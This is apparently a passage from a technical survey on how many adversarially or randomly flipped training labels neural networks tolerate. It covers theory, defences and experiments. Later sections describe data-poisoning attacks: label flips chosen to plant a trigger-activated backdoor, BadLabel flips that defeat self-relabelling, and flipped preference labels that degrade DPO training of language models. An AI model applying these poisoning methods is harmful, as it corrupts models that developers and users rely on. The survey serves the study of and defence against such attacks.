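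A trimmed loss cannot distinguish correct labels from flipped ones when the network can fit every labelling of its training set. Suppose an adversary has flipped 100 of 1,000 labels and the learner ignores the 100 worst-fitted examples. The trimmed loss is zero for a network that fits only the 900 correct labels, for one that fits all 1,000 observed labels, and for one that fits the 100 flipped labels and 800 of the correct ones.

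The sigmoid loss is bounded by 1, so when 10% of the labels are flipped, a network that confidently predicts the true class of every example has an average loss of about 0.1. A network that has memorized the flipped labels has a lower loss, near zero. The guarantee by Zhao and colleagues for bounded losses assumes that training reaches the global minimum, but here the global minimum fits all the wrong labels.

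Something must still favour good fits over bad ones, because the small Inception network also fits the true labels perfectly and then classifies 86% of new images correctly. Weight decay, the usual penalty on large weights, does not explain this. Zhang and colleagues found that the Inception and fully connected networks still fitted random CIFAR-10 labels perfectly with weight decay, although AlexNet failed to converge. On ImageNet, a network trained with weight decay and dropout, which switches off random units during training, still fitted about 90% of the random labels. A strong enough penalty would prevent memorization, since a network with all its weights near zero gives almost the same output for every image. But ordinary settings do not prevent it, so any tolerance of flipped labels has to come from a tighter restriction on the fitted function or from the path that training takes.

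### Limiting the function instead of the weights

The classical breakdown point is defined by whether the parameters stay bounded, but networks with very different weights can make the same predictions. For example, the score $abx$ depends on the weights only through the product $ab$. Even when the weights are bounded, the fitted function can still rise to a sharp peak at each outlier.

*Outlier-robust neural network training*, by Okuno and Yagishita, therefore defines breakdown through how much the fitted function varies. With a single input variable, the variation is

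$$C(f)=\int \big|f^{(k)}(x)\big|^q\,dx,$$

where $f^{(k)}$ is the $k$-th derivative. With $k=1$ and $q=2$, it is the integral of the squared slope. With several inputs it becomes a weighted average over partial derivatives. The functional breakdown point is the smallest share of replaced examples that can make $C(f)$ infinite. Okuno and Yagishita train a regression network by minimising

$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{h} r_{(i)}^2+\lambda\,C(f),$$

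where $r_{(1)}^2\le r_{(2)}^2\le\dots$ are the squared errors in increasing order. The first term is a trimmed loss that keeps the $h$ best-fitted examples, and the second is a penalty on roughness. They prove that the functional breakdown point is at least

$$\frac{n-h+1}{n}.$$

With 100 examples and $h=90$, this means that ten replaced examples cannot make the variation infinite.

The proof compares the fitted network with any fixed function, such as one that outputs zero everywhere. If the adversary replaces at most $n-h$ examples, at least $h$ clean ones remain, so the trimmed loss of the zero function is at most $\frac{1}{2n}\sum_i y_i^2$ over the clean responses, whatever the adversary did. The fitted network minimises the objective, so its value is no higher, and $\lambda C(f)$ cannot exceed this bound.

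This argument does not require most of the kept examples to be clean. Suppose the learner keeps 40 of 100 examples, which gives a bound of 61%, and the adversary changes 60 responses to one million. A network that outputs one million everywhere fits 40 of the changed examples exactly and has no variation, so it minimises the objective. By this definition the network has not broken down, even though all its predictions are absurd.

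The definition is even less informative for flipped labels. If the classes are $-1$ and $+1$, the zero function has a squared error of 1 on every example under any labelling, so $C(f)$ can never exceed $1/(2\lambda)$. As with penalised logistic regression, flipping every label reverses every prediction without causing a breakdown, because $f$ and $-f$ have the same variation. The theorem covers adversarial flips, but it guarantees only that $f$ is smooth, and a smooth function can still make wrong predictions.

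The smoothness penalty does help in practice. Okuno and Yagishita took 100 noisy values of a wave-like function that lies between $-1$ and 1, and replaced three of them with values near 5. A network trained with the trimmed loss alone was accurate over most of the area but had a sharp peak at each outlier, and its mean squared error was 0.187. The error was 0.356 with the smoothness penalty alone and 0.064 with both. In a related comparison, networks trained with Huber's loss, which grows only linearly for large errors, had an average error of 0.634, though their errors varied widely over the five runs. A linear model with the same loss could fit neither the waves nor the outliers, and its average error was 0.124.

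These outliers were few and randomly placed, so the experiment doesn't test the worst case. The theorem also assumes that training finds the global minimum, but the proof for the training algorithm shows only that the algorithm comes close to a stationary point at some step during training.

### Corrupted responses that go to infinity

A much stronger-looking result comes from Ghosh and Jana (2026), in *Provably robust learning of regression neural networks using β-divergences*. Their method, rRNet, trains a regression network with a density power divergence, a measure of mismatch that gives little weight to responses the model considers very unlikely. If the errors are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, and $\sigma$ is fixed, this amounts to minimising the average of

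$$1-e^{-\beta r^2/(2\sigma^2)},$$

where $r$ is the error on an example and $\beta$ is a setting between 0 and 1. An error of $s$ standard deviations pulls on the fit in proportion to $s\,e^{-\beta s^2/2}$. With $\beta=0.5$, the pull is 0.78 at one standard deviation, 0.32 at three and about $10^{-10}$ at ten. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the method becomes least squares, where the pull is just $s$.

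Ghosh and Jana prove that rRNet has an asymptotic breakdown point of 1/2 for every $\beta$ above zero, and that least squares has a breakdown point of 0. Breakdown here means that the predictions at the training inputs, or the estimated $\sigma$, go to infinity. This definition avoids the problem of different weights giving the same function.

The proof assumes that the corrupted responses eventually leave every bounded set. Flipping a label coded as 0 or 1 moves it by only 1, so flips never satisfy this assumption. The assumption matters because the method ignores bad data only when they are far away. For example, suppose the network is the simplest possible one, a single constant, with $\sigma$ fixed at 1 and $\beta=0.5$. The clean responses are normally distributed around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the adversary adds the same amount to 40% of them. Adding 10 moves the fitted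 constant by less than a millionth, but adding 1 moves it by 0.39, almost as much as it moves the mean.

The theorem also assumes that each training input has a whole distribution of responses and that the adversary corrupts the same share $\varepsilon$ of them at every input, so at least half of the responses at each input stay clean. A real training set often has one label per input. If the adversary flips that label, the input has no clean label, and a network with enough capacity can fit the wrong one. Ghosh and Jana also assume that the network can represent the true relationship exactly, and their result applies to the global minimum of the expected loss. For the training algorithm itself, they prove convergence to stationary points.

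### Symmetric losses and random flips

For classification, most of the theory deals with random flips. It builds on a condition from Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*. A loss $L$ for $k$ classes is symmetric if its values over all possible labels add up to the same constant $C$, whatever the network outputs:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k}L(f(x),i)=C .$$

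Suppose each label flips with probability $\eta$ and is then equally likely to become any wrong class. Writing $R(f)$ for the expected loss on clean labels, the expected loss on the noisy ones is

$$(1-\eta)R(f)+\frac{\eta}{k-1}\big(C-R(f)\big)=\frac{C\eta}{k-1}+\left(1-\frac{\eta k}{k-1}\right)R(f).$$

When $\eta$ is below $(k-1)/k$, the factor in front of $R(f)$ is positive, so the same network minimises both $R(f)$ and the risk on the flipped labels. This extends the calculation for the sigmoid loss to many classes, with the same limit on evenly spread flips.

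The mean absolute error is symmetric, meaning that its sum over all possible labels is constant. If the network gives the observed label probability $p$, the loss is $2(1-p)$, so with ten classes the sum is always 18. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers, is $-\log p$, and its sum is not constant. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) gives a general way to make a non-symmetric loss symmetric.

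However, the guarantee compares expected losses, while a network trains on one particular set of flips. At a flip rate of 40% with ten classes, the formula for the mean absolute error becomes $0.8+0.556\,R(f)$. The lowest possible expected noisy loss is therefore 0.8, which a network reaches if it always gives the true class. On 1,000 training images with 400 flipped labels, that network also has an average training loss of 0.8. But a network that has memorized the 400 flips has a training loss of zero. It would lose this advantage on a fresh set of flips, but the training loss does not include one.

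Ghosh and colleagues also allow the flip rate to depend on the input. Then they need some network with no clean loss at all, or they get a weaker bound. If the best clean loss is $\rho$ and the flip rate never exceeds $\eta_{\max}$, the clean loss after training on noisy labels is at most

$$\frac{\rho}{1-k\eta_{\max}/(k-1)} .$$

With ten classes, a best loss of 0.05 and flip rates up to 60%, the bound on the loss is 0.15. An adversary who chooses a label and flips it sets that label's flip rate to 1, which exceeds the limit of $(k-1)/k$ for any number of classes, so these results do not cover adversarial flips.

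Jana and Ghosh (2026), in *rSDNet*, applied the divergence approach to classification. Their losses are not exactly symmetric, but the sum over the possible labels stays within fixed limits, which is enough to bound the damage from random flips. For one member of the family, the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the observed label, the bound with ten classes is

$$\text{excess loss}\le\frac{9\eta}{9-10\eta}.$$

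The bound is 0.26 at a flip rate of 20%, 0.72 at 40% and 1.125 at 50%. A network that gives every class a probability of 10% has a loss of only 0.9, so the bound rules out little at 40% and nothing at 50%. It also applies to the loss and does not directly limit the share of misclassified examples.

The rSDNet theorem again describes the global minimum of an expected loss. Jana and Ghosh use an influence function to study vanishingly small contamination, but only of the inputs, not the labels. The breakdown point of one half therefore applies to regression and does not cover flipped labels. The guarantees for classification do cover them, but not when an adversary chooses which labels to flip.

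### Stopping before the network fits the flips

Stopping training early can keep a network from memorizing flipped labels. Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak (2019), in *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise*, prove that a network can learn the correct labels first and the flipped ones only much later.

Their data fall into $K$ tight clusters of roughly equal size, and all the examples in a cluster truly belong to the same class. The classes are numbers between $-1$ and 1, at least $\delta$ apart. The adversary may change up to a share $\rho$ of the labels in each cluster, in any pattern. A network with one hidden layer then trains on the squared loss by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. If the clusters are tight enough, the hidden layer is wide enough and

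$$\rho\le\frac{\delta}{8},$$

then after a number of steps at most proportional to $K$, the network very probably gives every training example its true class. It also classifies any new input that falls in one of the clusters correctly. The required width depends on the clusters and not on the number of examples.

The probability is over the random initial weights, so an adversary can choose the flips as long as it does so before training starts. Unlike the other theorems, this one applies to the network that gradient descent produces. Relabelling the training inputs with the stopped network's predictions repairs every flip.

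To see why it works, suppose all inputs in a cluster are identical. The network must then give them the same output, and minimising the squared loss moves that output towards their average label. If a quarter of the labels in a $+1$ cluster are flipped to $-1$, the average is 0.5, which is still closer to $+1$ than to $-1$. When the inputs differ slightly, the network can eventually separate them, but slowly. Gradient descent removes error quickly in directions where the output responds strongly to the weights, and the cluster averages lie in those directions. Differences within a cluster lie in directions where the response is weak. If the error in the averages shrinks 100 times faster than the error within clusters, about 95% of the within-cluster error remains when 99% of the error in the averages has gone.

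The averaging also shows where $\delta/8$ comes from. Changing a share $\rho$ of the labels moves a cluster's average by at most $2\rho$, and rounding to the nearest class gives the correct class while the shift is below $\delta/2$. That would allow any $\rho$ below $\delta/4$, which is twice the theorem's limit. With classes spaced evenly between $-1$ and 1, the limits for a single cluster are as follows.

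| Number of classes | Proved limit | Limit of averaging | Limit of a majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 25% | 50% |
| 10 | 2.8% | 5.6% | 50% |

Most of the loss with ten classes comes from putting the classes on a line, where flipping a label from one end to the other moves the average a long way. Classifiers normally have a separate output for each class, which would avoid this problem, but the theorem doesn't cover classifiers of that kind.

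The limit applies to every cluster separately. Suppose 10,000 messages in two classes form 100 clusters of 100. The theorem allows 2,500 flips if the adversary spreads them evenly, 25 per cluster, but 26 flips in one cluster, or 0.26% of the dataset, exceed the limit.

Training must stop before the network fits the flipped labels. Li and colleagues show that for a network to give outputs that differ by $\delta$ on two inputs a distance $\varepsilon_0$ apart, its weights must move at least about $\delta/\varepsilon_0$ from where they started. For labels of $-1$ and $+1$ on inputs 0.01 apart, that is about 200, ignoring constants. A wide enough network will move that far if it trains for long enough, provided that no two inputs are identical. The theorem gives the stopping time only up to an unspecified constant, so a defender would have to choose it another way, for instance by watching the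 error on examples with trusted labels.

Li and colleagues looked for the same structure in 10,000 photographs of aeroplanes and cars by measuring how strongly a network's outputs respond to its weights in each direction. Only 10 to 20 directions had a response greater than a tenth of the largest, both before and after training. This supports the idea that a few directions dominate, but it does not show that the correct labels lie in those directions and the flipped labels outside them. An adversary could also choose flips that follow a dominant direction, for example by flipping every photograph in one visually distinct group. The theorem rules this out by limiting the flips per cluster.

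### Networks drawn at random

*Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) removes the training path. Its learner picks at random from all the weight settings, within some range, that fit every observed label, including the flipped ones. Nobody can do this for a real network, and Madhow and Wang call the learning rule unrealistic. They study it to separate the effect of the architecture from that of gradient descent.

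In the version for classification, the adversary sees the training inputs and then changes any $m$ of the $n$ labels. Suppose that a small network with $w$ units in each of $d$ layers classifies every possible input correctly with some margin, and that the learner uses a bigger network with $W$ units in each of $D$ layers. Then, with high probability, the share of new inputs that the random network misclassifies is at most about

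$$\frac{W(wD+m)}{n},$$

times a constant and a factor that grows with $d$ and with the logarithms of the other quantities.

The proof compares the volumes of weight space that good and bad networks occupy. The big network can contain the small correct one, with the remaining units switched off by strongly negative biases. The weights leading out of those units then have no effect and can take almost any value, so a single small network corresponds to a large volume of the big network's weight space. To fit the flipped labels as well, the proof adds a narrow spike to the function at each flipped input, which takes roughly $4m/D$ extra units per layer. A bad network has to fit all the correct labels by luck. If it mislabels 10% of inputs, the chance that it labels 900 randomly drawn ones correctly is $0.9^{900}$, or less than $10^{-41}$.

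This is a real guarantee against adversarial flips for networks of any depth, but the numbers are weak. Take a million training examples in two classes, 1,000 of them flipped, a small network with 5 units per layer, and a big one with 60 units in each of 100 layers. The bound is

$$\frac{60\,(5\times100+1{,}000)}{1{,}000{,}000}=9\%,$$

before the constant and the logarithmic factor, which could easily push it past 100%. So even in the best case, flipping 0.1% of the labels allows an error of 9%. The part of the bound due to flips is $W$ times their share of the dataset, so it becomes useless once that share reaches $1/W$, about 1.7% here.

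Madhow and Wang also assume that the inputs are spread out along at least one variable, so that each spike can affect only one example. This excludes the newsletter with 20 identical issues, where no network could fit ten labels of each kind. They prove a similar bound for regression when the adversary can change $m$ responses by a limited amount. That limit suits labels better than rRNet's assumption that the responses go to infinity.

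The random network repairs none of the flipped labels in its own training set, because it reproduces them all by construction. To use such a network for relabelling, a defender would have to train it on one part of the data and apply its predictions to the rest.

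## Deep networks trained on growing shares of flipped labels

Ordinary deep networks have no useful guarantee against adversarial label flips, so researchers have to test how many flips a network tolerates. Which labels are flipped matters far more than how many. On CIFAR-10, some methods stay almost 90% accurate after 80% of the training labels are flipped at random, but flipping 1,000 chosen labels (2% of the training set) can plant a hidden behaviour in a network.

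### Random flips

Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, trained a convolutional network on MNIST with 100 randomly labelled examples for every correctly labelled one. It still classified 91% of the test digits correctly. That ratio suggests that 99% of the labels were wrong, but a random label is right by chance once in every $K$ classes. With $\alpha$ random labels for each correct one, the share of wrong labels is

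$$\frac{\alpha}{1+\alpha}\cdot\frac{K-1}{K}.$$

For $\alpha=100$ and ten classes, 89% of the labels are wrong, just below the 90% limit for evenly spread flips. Of every 101 labels on images of a given digit, about 11 are correct and each wrong digit has ten. In the same study, a 101-layer network reached 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 82% of the training labels wrong.

Rolnick and colleagues kept all 60,000 correct MNIST labels and added six million random ones. Flipping labels to reach the same wrong share, 89%, would leave only about 6,500 correct. They found that reaching 90% accuracy took about 2,000 correct labels with $\alpha=10$ random labels per correct one, and about 10,000 with $\alpha=50$. The whole training set therefore had to grow 23-fold, from 22,000 examples to 510,000, as the wrong share rose from 82% to 88%. Sampling error explains most of this growth. The correct class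 leads each wrong one by a share $1/(1+\alpha)$ of the labels, and detecting a lead that is 51/11 times smaller takes about $(51/11)^2\approx21$ times as many examples.

The network also tolerated uneven flips. With 20 random labels for each correct one, biasing the random labels towards one wrong class made little difference until that class was nearly as common as the correct one. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proved that some networks can reach the limit for evenly spread flips when data are unlimited.

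On a dataset of fixed size, ordinary training does much worse. In *BadLabel*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024) trained a standard network on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels flipped at random. Test accuracy peaked at 79.9%, then fell to 64.8% by the end of training as the network memorized the flipped labels. With 80% of the labels flipped, final accuracy was 17.2%.

### Relabelling with the network's own predictions

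Many recent defences use the network's own predictions to replace suspicious labels. DivideMix, a well-known example, trains two networks. After a few passes through the data, it sorts the examples into a low-loss group, whose labels it keeps, and a high-loss group, whose labels it replaces with predictions. Each network sorts the data for the other, so neither trains directly on its own selection.

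This works well for random flips because networks tend to fit correct labels first, so the wrong ones still have high losses early in training. In the tests by Zhang, Song and colleagues, DivideMix finished at 94.7% accuracy with 40% of the CIFAR-10 labels flipped at random, and at 81.6% with 80% flipped. SOP, a 2022 method that learns a separate correction for each label, reached 89.8% with 80% flipped.

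Self-relabelling can also reinforce a network's mistakes. Suppose 200 of 1,000 training labels are wrong, and a network predicts the true class of 950 of the images. Replacing every label with the network's prediction cuts the errors from 200 to 50. But the remaining errors are no longer random, because they fall on images that the network easily mistakes for another class. A second network trained on the new labels will probably learn the same mistakes with more confidence. The loss then falls on both the training images and any held-out images that the first network relabelled, so it doesn't reveal the 50 errors.

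If the network starts out wrong about a whole group, as it may with the newsletter after 11 flips, relabelling makes the nine correct labels wrong too. Using two networks helps little, because both learned from the same 11 flips.

### Flips between similar classes

Annotators are more likely to confuse a cat with a dog than with a lorry, so real errors tend to collect in a few wrong classes. *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues, 2022) imitates this on CIFAR-10 by flipping labels only to the one, two or five classes that look most similar to the true one. It tests four defences, including CleanLab, which removes examples whose labels look wrong. The table gives CleanLab's test accuracy. The last row gives the flip rate at which a wrong class becomes as common as the true one, if the flips are spread evenly over the permitted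 classes.

| Labels flipped | To one class | To two classes | To five classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 88.4% | 88.9% | 88.9% |
| 40% | 83.4% | 86.3% | 86.7% |
| 60% | 21.7% | 73.1% | 81.7% |
| 80% | 4.5% | 8.0% | 50.7% |
| Limit for evenly spread flips | 50% | 67% | 83% |

Accuracy drops abruptly once the flip rate passes the limit. When 80% of each class's labels are flipped to one wrong class, the network does worse than guessing because it has learned the wrong class for most images.

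Oyen and colleagues also let the chance of a flip depend on the individual image, so that images resembling another class were more likely to get its label. This lowered accuracy only slightly at moderate flip rates. Averaged over the four defences and the three numbers of wrong classes, accuracy fell from 88.5% to 88.2% with 20% of labels flipped, and from 78.3% to 77.3% with 40% flipped.

Their worst case was far more harmful, but they tested it only on artificial data. It relabels the points furthest from any class boundary with their next most likely class, which creates a false boundary inside a region where the true class is obvious. In a test on points in the plane with ten classes, flipping 10% or 20% of the labels this way significantly lowered the accuracy of a small network. An adversary might well choose such errors, though real annotators would rarely make them.

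### BadLabel

BadLabel applies much the same idea to photographs. Zhang, Song and colleagues train a network on the correct labels and record how badly each wrong label fits each image. They then make the flips that fit worst. These flips tend to lie far from the class boundaries and form clusters, whereas the usual image-dependent flips lie close to the boundaries. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10, averaged over the last ten passes of training.

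| Training method | Kind of flip | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Random | 82.6% | 64.8% | 41.4% | 17.2% |
| Ordinary | Near boundaries | 85.2% | 74.1% | 52.2% | 28.0% |
| Ordinary | BadLabel | 75.3% | 55.7% | 35.7% | 13.4% |
| DivideMix | Random | 96.0% | 94.7% | 94.6% | 81.6% |
| DivideMix | Near boundaries | 90.8% | 82.9% | 81.2% | 47.8% |
| DivideMix | BadLabel | 82.1% | 57.7% | 16.2% | 6.1% |
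| Robust DivideMix | Random | 95.3% | 94.7% | 94.1% | 61.0% |
| Robust DivideMix | BadLabel | 91.8% | 86.0% | 73.3% | 25.2% |

Flips near the boundaries hurt ordinary training less than random flips do, but they hurt DivideMix more. This makes sense, since a cat labelled "dog" does limited damage to a classifier but is hard to recognise as an error.

With BadLabel, self-relabelling can be worse than no defence. With 60% of labels flipped, DivideMix ends at 16.2% accuracy, about 20 points below ordinary training. ProMix, another method that selects apparently clean labels, already does worse than ordinary training with 40% flipped, reaching 44.1% accuracy against 55.7%. Zhang, Song and colleagues found that this happens because the wrong labels tended to have lower losses than the correct ones after five passes over data with 40% BadLabel flips, so a defence that treats low-loss labels as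 correct keeps many of the flips. Some methods coped with fewer flips, and ProMix still reached 94.6% with 20% flipped.

Zhang, Song and colleagues propose a remedy called Robust DivideMix. Early in training, a small, deliberately harmful change to the labels raises the losses of BadLabel flips more than those of correct labels, and the method uses this difference to choose its first set of trusted examples. It recovers much of the lost accuracy on CIFAR-10, which shows that the data still contained enough information to do better. It does less well on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, where it reaches 64.5% accuracy at 20% BadLabel flips, compared with 69.7% for ProMix. An adversary who knew about the test could also look for flips that pass it.

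### Adversarial flips in film reviews

Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks*, used 20,000 IMDB film reviews to test how well the language model RoBERTa could tell positive reviews from negative ones. To choose which labels to flip, they first trained the model on the correct labels and ranked the reviews by how much small changes in the input changed the loss. They then flipped the labels of the top 10% to 40%.

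Their defence, FLORAL, replaces the model's final layer with a kernel SVM and trains it against a simulated attacker. In each round, the attacker finds the examples with the most weight in the current SVM and flips the labels of a random half of them, and the SVM then takes one training step on the result. The table compares FLORAL with RoBERTa on its own, an ordinary SVM, and an SVM trained after relabelling with Paudice and colleagues' nearest-neighbour rule.

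| Labels flipped | RoBERTa | Nearest-neighbour relabelling | Ordinary SVM | FLORAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.1% | 91.1% | 91.1% | 91.1% |
| 10% | 90.3% | 90.1% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| 25% | 86.1% | 87.7% | 88.9% | 89.0% |
| 30% | 83.6% | 83.2% | 87.9% | 88.0% |
| 35% | 80.5% | 76.7% | 86.6% | 87.1% |
| 40% | 77.2% | 70.6% | 85.8% | 86.4% |

FLORAL beats RoBERTa by nine points when 40% of the labels are flipped, but almost all of that gain comes from using an SVM. Adversarial training adds only about half a point. The SVMs also use features from a trained RoBERTa, and it is unclear from the description of the experiment whether that model was trained on correct or flipped labels. If it was trained on correct labels, the SVMs benefited from information that a real defender would not have.

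The attack is also far from the worst possible. Half the reviews are positive, so an adversary who flipped 30% of the labels, all in one class, could make a model misclassify that whole class and lose half its accuracy. RoBERTa was still right 83.6% of the time when this attack flipped 30% of the labels, so these results are weak evidence about its breakdown point.

FLORAL also repairs some labels implicitly. On a toy dataset with two input variables, it undid 25–35% of the flips.

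In Bal and colleagues' tests on the digits 1 and 7, the effect of nearest-neighbour relabelling depended heavily on the attack. When their own attack flipped 10% of the labels, relabelling raised an SVM's accuracy from 92.0% to 97.7%. At 25%, it raised accuracy from 74.1% to 79.5%. But when an older attack flipped 25%, relabelling lowered accuracy from 71.3% to 52.6%. Paudice and colleagues had reported that, with relabelling, there was almost no loss of accuracy on the same two digits when 20% of the labels were flipped.

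### Choosing new flips at every step

In distributed training, several participants compute gradients on their own data and a server averages them. A malicious participant who can submit any gradient can easily ruin the model. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels*, asked how much of this damage an attacker can do by flipping labels alone.

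In logistic regression, each flip shifts the gradient by a fixed multiple of the flipped example's input, so the attacker can push training only in directions that combine existing inputs. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi's attacker chooses the flips that most reduce the agreement between the corrupted gradient and the honest one, choosing again on every pass through the data. The attacker kept the model's accuracy near random guessing while controlling less than 25% of the examples and being allowed to flip only some of those. For a given number of flips, it did more harm when it could choose them from a larger share of the data.

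El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi call their 2025 result the first evidence that flipping labels alone can make a model unusable, but Xiao and colleagues had already pushed SVMs to 50% error in 2012 by flipping 10% of the labels in a fixed training set. The 2025 attacker can also flip different labels on each pass, which the usual definition of a breakdown point doesn't allow, so relabelling the data once before training would not stop it. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi tested only logistic regression and leave larger models to future work.

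### A hidden behaviour from 1,000 labels

Flipped labels can do damage that barely lowers overall accuracy. Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023), in *Label Poisoning is All You Need*, showed that label flips alone can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a particular pattern. They changed 2% of the CIFAR-10 labels, or 1,000 of 50,000, and left the training images unchanged. The network then gave the attacker's chosen class to 99.4% of the test images that carried the pattern, while its accuracy on ordinary images fell by only 1.8%. To choose the labels, they looked for flips that would affect training in much the same way as images containing the pattern.

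Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, studied the same attack with 1,500 flips. In one version, which makes the network classify marked trucks as deer, 1,297 of the flips fell on trucks. The flips changed 3% of all labels but 26% of the truck labels, so the attack is much more concentrated than the 3% suggests.

Their main experiment also measures how much the features a network learns from the data can mislead a defender. They scored each training label by how many of the nearest images had a different label, and changed only the features used to find those images. For an attack on dog and cat labels, they calculated the probability that a random flipped label gets a more suspicious score than a random correct one.

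| Source of the features | Probability that the flipped label looks more suspicious |
|---|---|
| Network trained on the flipped labels | 54.6% |
| DINOv2, a public image model that never saw the labels | 96.7% |
| Same network trained on correct labels | 99.5% |

Random guessing would score 50%, so the check is nearly useless on features learned from the flipped labels. This is direct evidence of the problem with self-relabelling. The network has moved the flipped images closer to the class in their wrong labels, so those labels look normal. Features from an outside model avoid this if they suit the images.

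Dey and Islam then deleted suspicious examples and retrained the network. SPECTRE, an established defence, cut the success rate of the truck attack to 1%, but deleted 20% of every class. A check that used the outside model's features to compare each image with its class average deleted 6%, and gave higher accuracy and a lower attack success rate. On three pairs of more similar classes, about a quarter of the attack survived. This check was the first to fail when the attacker knew which defence would be used.

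### Flipped preferences in language-model training

Developers commonly train language models on human preferences. An annotator reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one, so flipping a label swaps the winner and the loser. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then trains the model to make the preferred response more likely, relative to a copy of the model saved before DPO training.

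Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, flipped up to 40% of the labels in two preference datasets. Whether a pair was flipped depended on features such as the length of the responses. They compared DPO with their own method, FA-DPO, which estimates each pair's probability of being flipped while it trains the model. If the observed winner is truly better with probability $p$ and the flip probability is $\varepsilon$, the annotator's label appears with probability

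$$(1-\varepsilon)p+\varepsilon(1-p).$$

When the estimated $\varepsilon$ is above one half, training pushes the model towards the response marked as worse, which amounts to relabelling the pair. The table shows how often a one-billion-parameter model ranked unflipped test pairs correctly.

| Labels flipped | UltraFeedback, DPO | UltraFeedback, FA-DPO | HH_Golden, DPO | HH_Golden, FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
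| None added | 68.2% | 73.1% | 98.9% | 99.6% |
| 10% | 61.8% | 67.2% | 93.5% | 99.2% |
| 20% | 58.6% | 69.8% | 83.5% | 98.1% |
| 30% | 55.4% | 71.0% | 73.3% | 99.0% |
| 40% | 51.9% | 70.8% | 58.6% | 98.8% |

By this measure, flipping 40% of the labels brings DPO close to chance on UltraFeedback, while FA-DPO loses little. Results were similar for larger models. With 40% flipped, Llama-3.1-8B ranked 65.0% of pairs correctly after DPO and 78.9% after FA-DPO. But the test suits FA-DPO unusually well, because the flips depended in a fixed way on a few features, including response length, where FA-DPO looks for a pattern. An adversary would avoid leaving such a clear pattern.

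Whether flipped labels count as causing a breakdown can depend on whether we measure a model's ranking accuracy or the quality of its responses. Xu and colleagues had another language model compare each trained model's responses with those from before preference training. On HH_Golden, flipping 10% of the labels cut DPO's win rate from 87.0% to 34.1%, so training had made the responses worse, even though the model still ranked 93.5% of test pairs correctly. On UltraFeedback, with 40% of the labels flipped, the model ranked pairs barely better than chance, but its win rate was 64.4%, close to the 67.0% without added flips.

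Random flips seem easier to handle here too. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) introduces RW-DPO, which gives less weight to suspicious pairs. With 10%, 20% and 30% of the labels flipped at random, judges preferred the RW-DPO model to one trained by ordinary DPO on unflipped labels 53.4%, 53.7% and 55.1% of the time. At most half of the pairs RW-DPO flagged had been flipped. Reversing the labels of all flagged pairs would therefore have introduced at least as many errors as it removed, which is a good reason to reduce their weight instead.

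Relabelling can still help with errors in human data. *RLTHF: Targeted Human Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2025) describes reversing every human preference label that differed from a model's, which was 25% of the labels in one dataset and 20% in another. Training on the revised labels gave better win rates than training on the originals. This suggests that the reversals did more good than harm, though it doesn't show how many of the reversed labels were wrong. The remaining experiments treated the revised labels as the truth, so they could not detect errors that the model had introduced.

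For adversarial flips, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, propose removing the $K$ pairs whose flips could change the training gradient most, whether or not they look suspicious. In the simplified models they analyse, one can calculate each pair's possible effect $s_i$ before training. If $s_{(1)}\ge s_{(2)}\ge\dots$ are these effects in order and $N$ is the number of pairs, then after trimming, $K$ flips leave the gradient within

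$$\frac{K s_{(K+1)}+\sum_{j=1}^{K}s_{(j)}}{N}+\frac{K s_{(K+1)}}{N-K}$$

of its clean value. Without any defence, however, $K$ flips can change the gradient by at most $\sum_{j=1}^{K}s_{(j)}/N$, which is never larger. This bound therefore can't show that trimming helps. A tighter version, which uses the actual effect of removing the pairs, may do so on some datasets. In experiments, trimming helped most when the attacker concentrated on the pairs with the largest possible effects.

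### Which kind of failure each experiment measures

None of these experiments finds the most damaging set of flips for a deep network. If an attack succeeds by flipping 2% of the labels, the breakdown point for that kind of failure is at most 2%, but a network that survives 40% flipped labels might still fail with a different set of flips. The table lists the main results and the kind of failure measured in each.

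| Study | Kind of flip | Share flipped | Outcome | Definition of breakdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rolnick and colleagues | Random, with all correct labels kept | 89% | 91% accuracy on MNIST | Overall error passes a limit |
| Zhang and colleagues (2024) | Random | 80% | DivideMix 82%, ordinary training 17% | Overall error passes a limit |
| Zhang and colleagues (2024) | BadLabel | 60% | DivideMix 16%, ordinary training 36% | Overall error passes a limit |
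| Oyen and colleagues | To one similar class | 40% and 60% | CleanLab falls from 83% to 22% | Overall error passes a limit |
| Bal and colleagues | Influential reviews | 40% | RoBERTa 77%, FLORAL 86% | Overall error passes a limit |
| El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi | Adversarial, chosen again on each pass | Part of the under 25% controlled | Near-random accuracy in logistic regression | Error no better than chance |
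| Jha and colleagues | Chosen to plant a backdoor | 2% | Backdoor works on 99.4% of marked images | Chosen predictions change |
| Xu and colleagues | Dependent on the responses | 40% | DPO ranks 52% of UltraFeedback pairs correctly | Ranking no better than chance |
| Xu and colleagues | Dependent on the responses | 10% | DPO wins 34% of comparisons on HH_Golden | Responses worse than before training |
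| *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* | Random | 10–30% | RW-DPO wins 53–55% of comparisons | Responses worse than after DPO on unflipped labels |
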